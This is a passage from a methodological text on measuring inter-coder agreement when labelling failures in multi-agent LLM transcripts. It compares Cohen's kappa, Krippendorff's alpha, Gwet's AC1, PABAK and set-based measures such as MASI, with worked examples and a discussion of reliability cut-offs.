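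The coders may also have read some of the second- and third-round transcripts during open coding, since these came from the collection the experts had used to derive the taxonomy. The later test is stronger in this respect because the systems were new and the team made no further changes to the taxonomy. It was probably small, though, since the published human-labelled set has 21 transcripts, and if 15 of them come from the three rounds, six remain for this test. Still, a kappa of 0.79 on unfamiliar systems is better evidence that the definitions carry over to new systems than a kappa of 0.92 on familiar ones.

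### Shared understanding and written instructions

MAST's figures indicate that three people who developed a taxonomy together could apply it consistently to transcripts they had not discussed. Like ARFT's 0.85, these figures don't show that someone new to the taxonomy could do the same. After ten hours of arguing over particular cases, the three coders presumably shared an idea of which repetitions are "unnecessary", while a newcomer has only a one-sentence definition and some examples. A team that adopts MAST should therefore measure its own coders' agreement rather than rely on the 0.88.

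A team can test its written instructions only by giving them to someone who took no part in discussing them. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer at Meta sorted 20 incidents into six classes, using the class definitions and descriptions of the incidents, without examples or prior discussion. The engineer's choices matched the author's on all 20 incidents (kappa = 1.00), including four that the engineer found ambiguous.

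That is the right kind of test, but it was easier than coding transcripts. Each incident received exactly one label, and the writer of each description had already decided which facts mattered, whereas a coder with 15,000 lines of transcript has to find those facts first. The engineer was also an experienced evaluation specialist who had written a work the paper cites, and so may have shared some of the paper's assumptions that an ordinary newcomer would lack.

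Even expert coders can disagree. Four expert annotators labelled failed runs for *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of what agents lose when they have to coordinate. Their Fleiss' kappa (a form of kappa for more than two coders) was only 0.398 on whether the agents had properly grounded what they told each other. Typical grounding failures include stating a count without confirming it or assuming that a mapping is correct. To mark one, a coder has to decide that an agent should have confirmed something and didn't. Agreeing on a missing step is harder than agreeing on an event such as a repeated command, so the codebook entry for a missing step should specify when the step was due.

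Coders also agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, the annotators' sets of labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific failures, where 1 means identical sets. If new coders still disagree about which of two narrow labels applies after several rounds of training, the team can report the broad category that contains both.

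It helps to have two newcomers label the same fresh transcripts, and to compare their labels with the builders' as well as with each other's. If the newcomers disagree, the wording is unclear. If they agree but differ from the builders, the wording is clear but describes a different category than the builders intended. Comparing one newcomer with one builder would not show which problem you have.

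### Criteria drift

Even a coder who works alone can apply a label differently in the afternoon than in the morning. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine practitioners using a tool called EvalGen to grade a language model's outputs. The model's task was to pick out the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they changed those criteria as they graded, an effect the researchers named criteria drift.

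Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two participants at first failed any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

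Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria and found that useful, but participants who graded first still refined their criteria as they went on, and some went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Drift can make two models look different when they behave the same. Suppose a coder labels 100 transcripts from model A and then 100 from model B. Each model repeats a step in 30 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent only re-reads a file. The coder marks every repetition at first but has stopped marking the re-reading by the start of model B's transcripts. The coder therefore records a rate of 30% for model A and 20% for model B. If the coder labels all 200 transcripts in random order, the drift affects both models about equally. Relabelling the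 first 20 transcripts at the end, without looking at the old labels, gives an estimate of how far the coder's standard has moved.

A second coder may not notice the change. Two coders who discuss cases every week may relax their standard together, so their agreement stays high.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on fixed criteria given more time, because they were adapting the criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt brings new outputs. They compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive, and to teachers who revise a marking scheme partway through and regrade. The study shows that drift happens, but it was short and had only nine participants, so it doesn't show how long drift lasts.

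Shankar was later more optimistic, writing in a May 2025 course discussion, archived in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*, that the search for new failure modes always converges eventually, after a couple of rounds in simple domains and perhaps ten in complex ones. This remark is informal and has no data behind it. It is also compatible with the earlier doubts, since a team may stop finding new failures while its coders keep reinterpreting the old ones.

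Much of the later discussion assumes that drift will occur and advises on how to work with it. *Standout Ideas from Lesson 3 and Chapter 4 of the Course Reader* (2025), a set of notes on an AI evaluation course, recommends looking at data before writing the rubric for an LLM judge, for the same reason that coders read transcripts before naming categories. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a University of New Hampshire blog post, cautions that people who grade before seeing any machine score avoid being swayed by it but face a complex rubric without support, and that two of them will still interpret the rubric differently.

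Coders' interpretations of the codes can drift without harm during the calibration rounds, because the team is still revising the codebook. After the final round, the team freezes the text and starts labelling the transcripts for the final count. Any later change to a definition must apply to every coder, and the team has to relabel the transcripts it affects.

### Whether one coder is enough

People who code data professionally disagree about whether this process is worth the time it takes. Content analysts consider a second coder essential because one person's work cannot show that the coding is reproducible.

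The best-known opposition within qualitative research to using multiple coders and agreement statistics comes from Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, a method in which researchers interpret interviews and similar material by developing themes from it. In *One size fits all?* (2021), Braun and Clarke recall an anonymous reviewer who wanted them to explain how they had tried to avoid bias. They think the request misunderstands the method, because the researcher's own perspective helps produce the analysis and they would expect another researcher to arrive at a different one. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions* about the method explains that this is why they do not advocate multiple coders or agreement statistics for it.

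Braun and Clarke also criticise the idea that themes "emerge" from data, as if they had been there all along. Cemri and colleagues write that grounded theory lets failure modes emerge organically, yet they also explain that they concentrated on failures that better system design might reduce. Six experts with a different interest could have read the same 150 transcripts and produced a different list. Braun and Clarke's criticism therefore seems fair here, and a high kappa would not resolve it, because kappa measures how consistently people apply a list, not whether other lists would also have been reasonable.

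Their argument doesn't extend to counting, and they don't claim it does. They distinguish their method from approaches that use a structured codebook and several coders. Someone who reports that agents repeat a step in 30% of runs is making a claim about the agents, which fails if another careful coder would have found 15%. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* takes a similar middle position. It acknowledges the objection that coders can't achieve objective agreement, particularly when the codes come from the data, but advises researchers to choose checks that suit their method and to seek external reliability where appropriate. For failure coding, one thoughtful reader may be enough while a team is looking for categories, but the team needs a second once it starts to publish percentages.

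Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach the evaluation course, object on practical grounds. In *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), they advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", for example a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. The expert can take advice but makes the final decision, which prevents conflicts over labels and keeps too many opinions from stalling the work. They add that a company that seems to need five experts to judge one interaction may have a product that tries to do too much. Larger organisations that work across several domains may need several annotators, and should then measure agreement between them.

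*Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?* gives two reasons to be sceptical about hiring outside annotators: an expert has unspoken knowledge that no rubric can fully capture, and outsiders may create more disagreement than they resolve.

This is good advice for a company deciding what to fix next. The expert's judgment is the standard the product has to meet, so a second opinion from someone less qualified adds little. But appointing one coder removes only the disagreements between coders. Shankar's own study with EvalGen found that individual graders were inconsistent, and it suggested majority votes or outside assessments as possible remedies. A single expert has the same inconsistency, but there is no second set of labels to reveal it. At the least, the expert should later relabel some early transcripts.

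Unspoken knowledge is also a reason not to rely on a single coder. If the expert's knowledge isn't in the codebook, nobody else can reproduce the counts, including the expert's successor and any language model the company later uses as a judge. Sometimes the expert's answer is only one of several good ones, and one coder's labels don't show which failures are ambiguous. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps more than one expert view of why a run failed, on the grounds that such failures are often open to several interpretations.

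A second coder can label just a sample of the transcripts. If an expert needs 15 minutes per transcript, 300 transcripts take 75 hours. Having a second person label a random 50 of them adds 12.5 hours, or about a sixth. The expert can still decide every final label, as long as the second coder works only from the codebook and the team calculates agreement before the two coders discuss their labels.

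## Computing agreement when one transcript can carry several labels

The standard coefficients for measuring agreement beyond chance are designed for coding in which each coder puts each item into exactly one category. When a transcript can carry several labels, two independent coders may agree on only some of them. A team can treat each label as a separate yes/no question and calculate a coefficient for each, or it can treat each coder's full set of labels for a transcript as one value and measure how much the two sets differ.

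In an invented example, two coders read 20 transcripts and use two labels. One is "repeats a step". The other is "withholds information", which applies when an agent fails to pass on something another agent needs.

| Label | Both mark it | Only coder 1 | Only coder 2 | Neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a step | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 |
| Withholds information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 90% | 0.44 |

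### Three formulas for a single label

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, has the form

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

Aₒ is the observed agreement, the share of transcripts on which the coders give the same answer. Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If coder 1 marks a share p₁ of the transcripts and coder 2 marks a share p₂, and both do so at random, then

Aₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

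Each coder marks "repeats a step" in nine of the 20 transcripts. The chance that both mark a transcript is 0.45², and the chance that neither does is 0.55², so Aₑ is 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and kappa is 0.395 / 0.495 = 0.80. Each coder marks "withholds information" in two transcripts, so Aₑ is 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

William Scott had proposed a similar coefficient, pi, in 1955. It replaces the coders' separate rates with their average, p, so that

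Aₑ = p² + (1 − p)².

Joseph Fleiss extended this pooled form to more than two coders in 1971. Observed agreement is then the share of coder pairs that agree. If two of three coders apply a label to a transcript and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that transcript is 0.33. Fleiss called his coefficient kappa although it generalises Scott's pi, and Artstein and Poesio note that many studies with several coders have since reported it under that name.

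Cohen's kappa and the pooled form are equal when both coders mark a label equally often, as they do here. They differ when one coder is stricter. If coder 1 marks 12 of 20 transcripts and coder 2 marks six of those 12 and no others, Cohen's kappa is 0.44 and the pooled coefficient is 0.39. Cohen's kappa is higher because its chance model includes the difference in strictness, so some of the resulting disagreement doesn't lower the coefficient.

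Artstein and Poesio recommend the pooled form for measuring reliability because it lowers the score when coders differ in strictness, which makes coding less reproducible. Cohen's version is useful for judging whether a marked failure actually happened, since agreement between a strict coder and a lenient one is better evidence of that than agreement between two like-minded coders. The choice rarely changes the result much. In an annotation study with 18 coders, Artstein and Poesio found that the results from pooled and separate rates did not differ until the third decimal place.

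The third coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between the values that different coders gave the same transcript. Dₑ is the average distance between all pairs of values in the collection, regardless of transcript or coder. For a yes/no label, the distance is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they differ.

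With that distance, alpha is almost the same as the pooled coefficient, but alpha includes a small-sample correction that multiplies the expected disagreement by M / (M − 1), where M is the total number of answers. Two coders and 20 transcripts give 40 answers for each label, and alpha is then 0.80 for "repeats a step" and 0.46 for "withholds information".

Alpha can handle missing answers, so a team doesn't have to record a skipped question as "no", a decision the coder never made. It also works with other distance functions, including ones that compare whole sets of labels.

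### Why the rare label has a lower kappa

The coders disagree on two transcripts for each label, but kappa is nearly twice as high for the common one. Critics call such a low kappa beside high raw agreement the kappa paradox. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified. When both coders mark a label equally often, they show that

κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − δ − ε),

where δ is the share of transcripts that both coders mark and ε is the share that each marks alone. For "withholds information", both are 0.05, so kappa is 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44.

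The second term is small for a rare failure, so kappa is close to the first term, the share of one coder's marks that the other coder also made. Each coder marked "withholds information" on two transcripts, and they had one transcript in common. A developer who looked at the transcripts one coder had marked would find that the other coder had also marked only half of them.

Kappa can be low even when most of the answers are right. If a failure is absent from 95% of transcripts, coders who answer "no" at random 95% of the time will usually be right. They can do this without recognising the failure, so their accuracy is weak evidence that the definition works.

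Kappa for a rare label is also unstable in a small sample. If coder 2 had marked the transcript that only coder 1 marked, kappa for "withholds information" would have been 0.77.

Alpha is hard to interpret when coders rarely or never mark a label. If one coder marks a label once in 20 transcripts and the other never does, raw agreement is 95% but alpha is exactly 0. If neither coder ever marks it, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, and *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets alpha to 0 by definition. That is reasonable, because data with no variation cannot show that the coders can tell presence from absence. A reader could still mistake the 0 for evidence that the coders confused the two, so the results table should show how often each coder marked each label.

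### Combining the labels into one figure

Readers often want a single figure for a whole taxonomy. The obvious choice is the mean of the kappas, which is 0.62 for the two labels in the example. The mean gives the rare label as much weight as the common one, although the rare label's kappa depends on far fewer marks. Unused labels can also lower the mean. If the codebook has 12 more labels that neither coder uses, and each is counted as an alpha of 0, the mean alpha for all 14 labels is 0.09.

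The team can instead average the observed agreement and the chance agreement across labels before applying the formula. For the two labels, average observed agreement is 0.90 and average chance agreement is (0.505 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.6625, so the coefficient is 0.2375 / 0.3375 = 0.70.

Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, show exactly what this calculation does. The result is a weighted average of the pooled coefficients for the individual labels:

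κ(all labels) = Σ wⱼκⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Here pⱼ is the share of all answers about label j that are "yes". The weight is largest for a label that coders mark half the time and 0 for a label that nobody uses. In the example, the weights are 0.495 for "repeats a step" and 0.18 for "withholds information". Adding the 12 unused labels changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction, so the coefficient stays at 0.70.

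Because of the weights, the combined figure also mostly reflects agreement on the common labels. If the coders had agreed on "withholds information" no better than chance, while using it just as often, the combined coefficient would still have been 0.59. A team whose most serious failures are rare needs to see the coefficients for those failures separately.

Another way to get one figure is to put every yes/no decision into a single list and calculate one kappa. In the example, the list has 40 decisions: nine joint marks, four disagreements and 27 joint omissions, which give a kappa of 0.75. Adding the 12 unused labels lengthens the list to 280 decisions and raises kappa to 0.81, although the coding is the same. This method assumes one chance rate for all labels, so the coders get credit for knowing that some labels are more common than others. A published kappa for a whole taxonomy is therefore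 hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it combined the labels.

### Gwet's AC1 and unused labels

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative to kappa. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for a yes/no label is

Aₑ = 2p(1 − p).

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) explains that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5. For "withholds information" it is 0.18, while kappa's is 0.82. AC1 is therefore (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88 for that label, compared with 0.80 for "repeats a step". Kappa ranks the two labels in the opposite order.

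PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for every yes/no label. Both AC1 and PABAK rise when the codebook contains labels that nobody uses.

| Measure | The two labels | With 12 unused labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 98.6% |
| Pooled coefficient, averaged across labels | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One kappa for all decisions in a list | 0.75 | 0.81 |
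| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| AC1 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Menzner and Leidner's decomposition explains the rise. When a team combines AC1 across labels, each label's weight is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the average share of transcripts that coders mark with that label. The weight is greatest for labels that coders always or never mark, so an unused label has both perfect agreement and the maximum weight. PABAK gives all labels the same weight, so the perfect scores of the 12 unused labels outweigh the scores of the two labels that the coders used.

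The same effect is larger in Menzner and Leidner's own example. It uses four sentences from news articles, which three annotators checked for 31 types of bias. The annotators made 28 marks out of a possible 372, and pairs of annotators agreed on 91.4% of decisions. The pooled coefficient was 0.23, AC1 was 0.90 and PABAK was 0.83. When Menzner and Leidner removed the 20 types that nobody had used, the pooled coefficient stayed at 0.23, but AC1 fell to 0.65 and PABAK to 0.52.

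Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, as Menzner and Leidner acknowledge. But the example shows that a researcher could report the same labels as very unreliable or very reliable, depending on the chance term they chose. For instance, only one annotator marked "cherry picking", and only once, so the annotators never agreed that the bias was present. The pooled coefficient for that type is −0.09, but AC1 is 0.80.

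Menzner and Leidner also calculate the lowest value each coefficient could have taken, given how often the annotators used each type. The minimum is −0.34 for the pooled coefficient, 0.70 for PABAK and 0.83 for AC1. An AC1 of 0.90 looks much less impressive when the minimum is 0.83. In the earlier example, the two coders applied "withholds information" four times in total, and AC1 would have been 0.76 even if they had never applied it to the same transcript.

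Removing unused labels after seeing the results does not solve the problem, because it changes what the coefficient describes. Menzner and Leidner would keep the full list if the annotators considered every label. They compare this to an aircraft maintenance checklist, where most boxes should stay empty but an empty box still means that an engineer has looked. Coders who choose labels from a long menu may never think about most of them. A form that requires a yes or no for each label takes longer to fill in, but it gives the team better grounds for counting joint omissions as agreement.

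### Whether AC1 should replace kappa

Supporters of AC1 regard kappa's sensitivity to prevalence as a defect. Gwet co-wrote *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compares the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses of 67 patients and describes kappa's statistical problems as well documented. Zec and colleagues report Gwet's explanation that kappa calculates expected agreement inadequately.

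AC1 may also vary less from sample to sample than kappa. It often did in simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, cited by Menzner and Leidner, that compared it with several versions of kappa for yes/no outcomes and more than two raters. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend AC1 where skewed prevalence and a small sample make kappa unstable, and failure coding often meets both conditions.

Menzner and Leidner found in simulations that the extra stability has a drawback. They generated data for three, five or ten annotators, 20 to 100 items and five to 25 labels. In one scenario, every annotator started from the same correct answers and flipped each one with a 10% probability.

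| Share of items with each label | Pooled coefficient | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The annotators are equally careful in both rows, so a supporter of AC1 could fairly object that the pooled coefficient shouldn't fall. The coefficient falls much further for rarer labels. Menzner and Leidner's formula gives about 0.25 for a label that belongs on 5% of items.

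But the same error rate makes a coder's marks less reliable when a failure is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain the failure. A coder who makes errors 10% of the time will, on average, catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly mark 95 of the other 950, so about two thirds of the coder's marks are wrong. The low coefficient understates how careful the coder was, but it is an accurate sign that the labels are unreliable.

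In another scenario, the annotators marked labels at random, all at the same rate. The pooled coefficient stayed close to 0 at every prevalence, but AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36 when the rate was 20%. For a label as rare as "withholds information", two coders who each marked a random tenth of the transcripts would have an even higher AC1, about 0.78. The coders in the example reached 0.88, and they could have reached most of that figure without being able to recognise the failure.

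Each coefficient has its own model of chance, so Menzner and Leidner don't conclude that one is generally more valid. They cite Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what the researcher is measuring and does not repair kappa. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, AC1 and kappa values cannot be compared, and the usual verbal grades for kappa are inappropriate for AC1.

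For failure labels, the pooled coefficient or alpha is a better main measure than AC1. Teams usually label failures to find out which transcripts contain them, and AC1 can be high even when coders cannot agree on which ones do. Teams can still report AC1 as well, provided they chose their main measure before calculating either. Menzner and Leidner recommend fixing the main chance model in advance and adding at least one other as a sensitivity check.

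### Comparing whole sets of labels

Agreement coefficients computed separately for each label don't show whether two coders would give a transcript the same overall description. To measure that, the team needs a distance between the coders' sets of labels. For example, if coder 1 marks a transcript with both "repeats a step" and "withholds information", and coder 2 marks it only with "repeats a step", their sets share one label and differ by one.

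Under exact match, similarity is 1 if the two label sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 here. Hamming distance is the share of labels in the codebook on which the coders disagree. Here they disagree on one of 14 labels, so the distance is 1/14 and the similarity is 13/14, or 0.93. If the codebook had only these two labels, the similarity would be 0.50.

Jaccard similarity ignores the labels that both coders left out. It is the number of labels the sets share divided by the number that appear in either set, which is 1/2, or 0.50. MASI, which Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced, multiplies Jaccard similarity by a further factor:

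- 1 if the sets are identical
- 2/3 if one set contains the other
- 1/3 if the sets overlap but each has a label that the other lacks
- 0 if they share nothing

Coder 1's set contains coder 2's, so MASI is 0.50 × 2/3 = 0.33. The 2/3 factor distinguishes a coder who only listed fewer labels from one who chose a different label. To use any of these similarities in alpha, the team converts it to a distance by subtracting it from 1.

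| Coder 1's labels | Coder 2's labels | Exact match | Hamming (14 labels) | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeats, withholds | repeats | 0 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| repeats, withholds | repeats, false success | 0 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| repeats | withholds | 0 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| none | repeats | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

Hamming similarity is the same in the second and third rows, although the coders share a label in only one of them. Its values are high because the many labels that neither coder used count as agreement.

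Raw similarities also need a correction for chance. When Menzner and Leidner's simulated annotators marked labels at random, their average MASI similarity was 0.35 at a marking rate of 20% and 0.79 at 80%. A team can correct for this by using the set distance in Krippendorff's alpha. Dₒ is then the average distance between two coders' sets for the same transcript, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two sets in the collection.

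*The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016) addresses coding in which a coder can give each unit several values rather than the usual one. Krippendorff's bootstrapping note adapts its formulas to such data by replacing single values with sets and the distance between values with a distance between sets. His software page, *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*, offers a program for multi-valued data with unordered categories.

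The 20-transcript example shows what set distances add. The counts for its two labels include four disagreements but do not show whether any two of them fall on the same transcript. Two versions of the example illustrate this. In both, the one transcript that both coders mark as withholding information is also one they both mark as repeating a step.

In the first version, the four disagreements are on four different transcripts. One "withholds information" disagreement is on a transcript that both coders mark as repeating a step, and the other is on a transcript with no other labels. In the second version, the disagreements are on only two transcripts, and on each, one coder marks only "repeats a step" and the other marks only "withholds information".

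| Distance used in alpha | Disagreements on four transcripts | Disagreements on two transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| MASI | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Jaccard | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Hamming | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Alpha with Hamming distance is the same in both versions because it depends only on the counts for each label. Apart from alpha's small-sample correction, it equals the earlier pooled coefficient of 0.70. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that this approach loses information about which labels occur together.

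The other three distances give a higher alpha in the second version because the coders' sets are identical on 18 transcripts instead of 16. Yet the second version may reveal a more serious fault in the codebook, because the coders seem to see the same event but disagree about which of two labels applies. A single coefficient would not reveal this, but a team could find it by listing the labels each coder used in each disagreement.

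The choice among exact match, Jaccard and MASI makes little difference here, since only a few transcripts have more than one label. It matters more when coders often give a transcript three or four labels.

### Transcripts with no labels

Jaccard similarity and MASI have no natural value when both sets are empty, because Jaccard becomes 0 divided by 0. The calculations above treat two empty sets as identical, which is sensible for failure coding because "nothing went wrong" is a real judgment and may be the most common one.

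Some researchers leave out items to which either annotator gave no label. In *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (Michelli, Tong and Shutova, 2024), two annotators could give each metaphor up to three of nine intentions. The alpha of 0.77 covers only the 301 of 360 items to which both assigned at least one intention, so it doesn't measure how well they agreed on whether a metaphor had any intention.

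In the first version of the 20-transcript example, the same rule would remove three of the four disagreements, because in each of those three, one coder assigned no labels. A team that leaves out transcripts without labels should therefore report agreement on "any failure or none" separately.

### Choosing a distance

Artstein and Poesio caution that several set distances may be justifiable for the same data and that each gives a different alpha. In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) found that the alpha that indicates acceptable data varies greatly with the task and the distance. A poor distance can also add noise and make agreement look worse than it is. An alpha of 0.75 with MASI is therefore not equivalent to 0.75 for a single yes/no label. A team should choose its distance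 before it sees the results.

A distance can also reflect the structure of a taxonomy. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which utterances are labelled as statements, requests for information, or checks, which lie somewhere between the other two. When they counted a confusion between a check and either of the other types as half a disagreement, the coefficient rose from 0.80 to 0.82.

A team with a nested taxonomy could count two different labels from the same group as half an agreement. The weight of one half is a judgment, so the team should also report the unweighted figure to show how much of the agreement comes from the weights.

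### When coders give different numbers of labels

A coder who assigns more labels is more likely to match another coder by chance. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations* for discourse relations, the links between sentences, such as reason or contrast. Two readings of the same link can both be right, so their coders may give it two labels.

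Suppose there are five equally likely categories, and two coders match if they share at least one label. If each gives one label, they match by chance 20% of the time. If each gives two, the second coder has ten possible pairs to choose from, and only three avoid both of the first coder's labels, so they match by chance 70% of the time. After correcting for chance, a 90% match rate with two labels each is about equivalent to a 75% match rate with one label each.

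Marchal and colleagues estimate chance agreement by simulation. For each item, a program draws random labels for each coder, based on how often that coder used each category and how often they gave one label or two. The average agreement over many repetitions is used as Aₑ in the usual formula. This works with any measure of overlap, including ones whose chance agreement is hard to derive by hand.

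The method was tested on 884 items that two experts had coded with 19 categories. The first expert gave two labels to 11.4% of the items, and the second did so for 65.5%. The adjusted agreement depends heavily on what counts as a match.

| What counts as agreement | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one shared label, with chance calculated after the non-matching labels are dropped | 0.73 |
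| At least one shared label, with simulated chance | 0.68 |
| F1, which also penalises labels that only one coder gave, with simulated chance | 0.50 |
| Augmented kappa, which treats several labels as uncertainty about a single correct one | 0.38 |

The first figure is too high because dropping the extra labels also leaves the extra chances to match out of the calculation. Augmented kappa is too low when failures occur together. If both coders give a transcript the same two labels, augmented kappa counts this as half an agreement, because labels picked at random, one from each coder's set, would match half the time. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, coders who agreed perfectly had an augmented kappa between 0.04 and 0.38.

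When several labels may be right, Marchal and colleagues recommend the second measure, which requires only one shared label, if the aim is one final label per item. That measure is too lenient for most failure breakdowns, which publish every label. One expert in the case study gave a second label almost six times as often as the other. If they had been coding failures, the published counts would have depended heavily on which of them did the work, and the second measure would have shown little of this difference. F1 or separate coefficients for each label would be more informative.

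Marchal and colleagues also prefer not to count it as agreement when both coders leave out a label. They reason that a coder with more than 40 categories probably considers only a few for each item. Menzner and Leidner call this choice defensible but object that it treats a label both coders rejected as though it had never been available. A team can settle the question by looking at its coding form. If coders had to answer yes or no for every label, their shared "no" answers are decisions and should count.

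### Which measure answers which question

The separate coefficients for each label are usually the most important figures for a published failure breakdown, because readers will use the counts separately. Positive agreement is a useful addition. It is the number of marks on which the coders agree divided by all the marks they made, counting two marks for each transcript that both coders marked. In the example, it is 16/18, or 0.89, for "repeats a step" and 2/4, or 0.50, for "withholds information". It isn't corrected for chance, but readers can understand it without knowing the formulas.

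| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Would other coders reproduce the marks for this label? | Pooled kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for that label |
| When one coder marks this failure, how often does the other? | Positive agreement |
| How consistent are the yes/no decisions across the codebook, with most weight on common labels? | Pooled coefficient averaged across labels, or alpha with Hamming distance |
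| Do coders give a transcript exactly the same set of labels? | Alpha with exact match |
| How much do the coders' sets overlap? | Alpha with Jaccard or MASI distance |
| Can a team rely on one final label per transcript? | At least one shared label, with simulated chance |
| Does the result depend on the chance model? | AC1 or PABAK beside the main coefficient, with the lowest possible value of each |

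Whichever measure it chooses, a team with two coders can publish four counts for each label: how many transcripts both coders marked, how many only the first marked, how many only the second marked, and how many neither marked. Readers can then calculate any label-by-label coefficient, including ones the team left out. To calculate the set-based measures, they also need the labels each coder gave each transcript before the coders discussed them.

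## Deciding whether the agreement is high enough

An alpha of 0.72 for a label counts as substantial agreement under one common convention but supports only tentative conclusions under another. Both conventions apply the same cutoffs regardless of what the team wants to do with the labels or how many transcripts the figure is based on.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Krippendorff's recommendations are the usual standard in content analysis. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* summarises them as follows. Researchers can in most cases treat data as reliable if alpha is at least 0.800, draw tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800, and should not accept the data if it is below 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the higher figure to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook that correlations between two hand-coded variables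 tend to be insignificant when reliability is below 0.8. The cut-off therefore came from practical experience with one kind of analysis. Krippendorff later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

Coders would get an alpha of about 0.8 if they agreed perfectly on 80% of the transcripts and labeled the other 20% at random.

The verbal scale many papers quote comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* includes it alongside a slightly different version by the statistician Douglas Altman.

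| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Altman | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00 | Poor | – | Reject |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Reject |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Reject |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Reject below 0.667, otherwise tentative |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Reliable |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary". They wanted consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely patients were to have multiple sclerosis.

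Artstein and Poesio doubt that a single cut-off suits every purpose. In one of their experiments, coders marked what expressions in a dialogue referred back to, and alpha ranged from 0.122 to 0.998 depending on the measure of distance between answers. They also point out that researchers have built useful collections of annotated text with agreement of only about 0.7. They would rather see a full account of how the coders worked, and a table of which labels the coders confused, than a minimum level of agreement for publication.

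Michelli and colleagues defend an alpha of 0.77 by citing Artstein and Poesio, whom they credit with the view that 0.7 is a more reasonable goal. But Artstein and Poesio write that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable quality in their own work, and that 0.8 is a good threshold if one is needed.

### What the labels are for

A developer looking for bugs can work with weak agreement, because somebody will read each marked transcript anyway. A wrong mark wastes some reading time. A missed failure is usually worse, so the team can read every transcript that either coder marked. If each of two coders finds 70% of the failures and their misses are independent, together they find 91%.

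Ranking models is more demanding, but a ranking can be right even when kappa is low. Suppose model A repeats a step in 30% of its runs and model B in 20%, and each coder gets a random 10% of decisions wrong. Kappa between two such coders would be only 0.57. Each would record about 34% for A and 26% for B, which narrows the gap from ten points to eight, but with enough transcripts the order would still be right.

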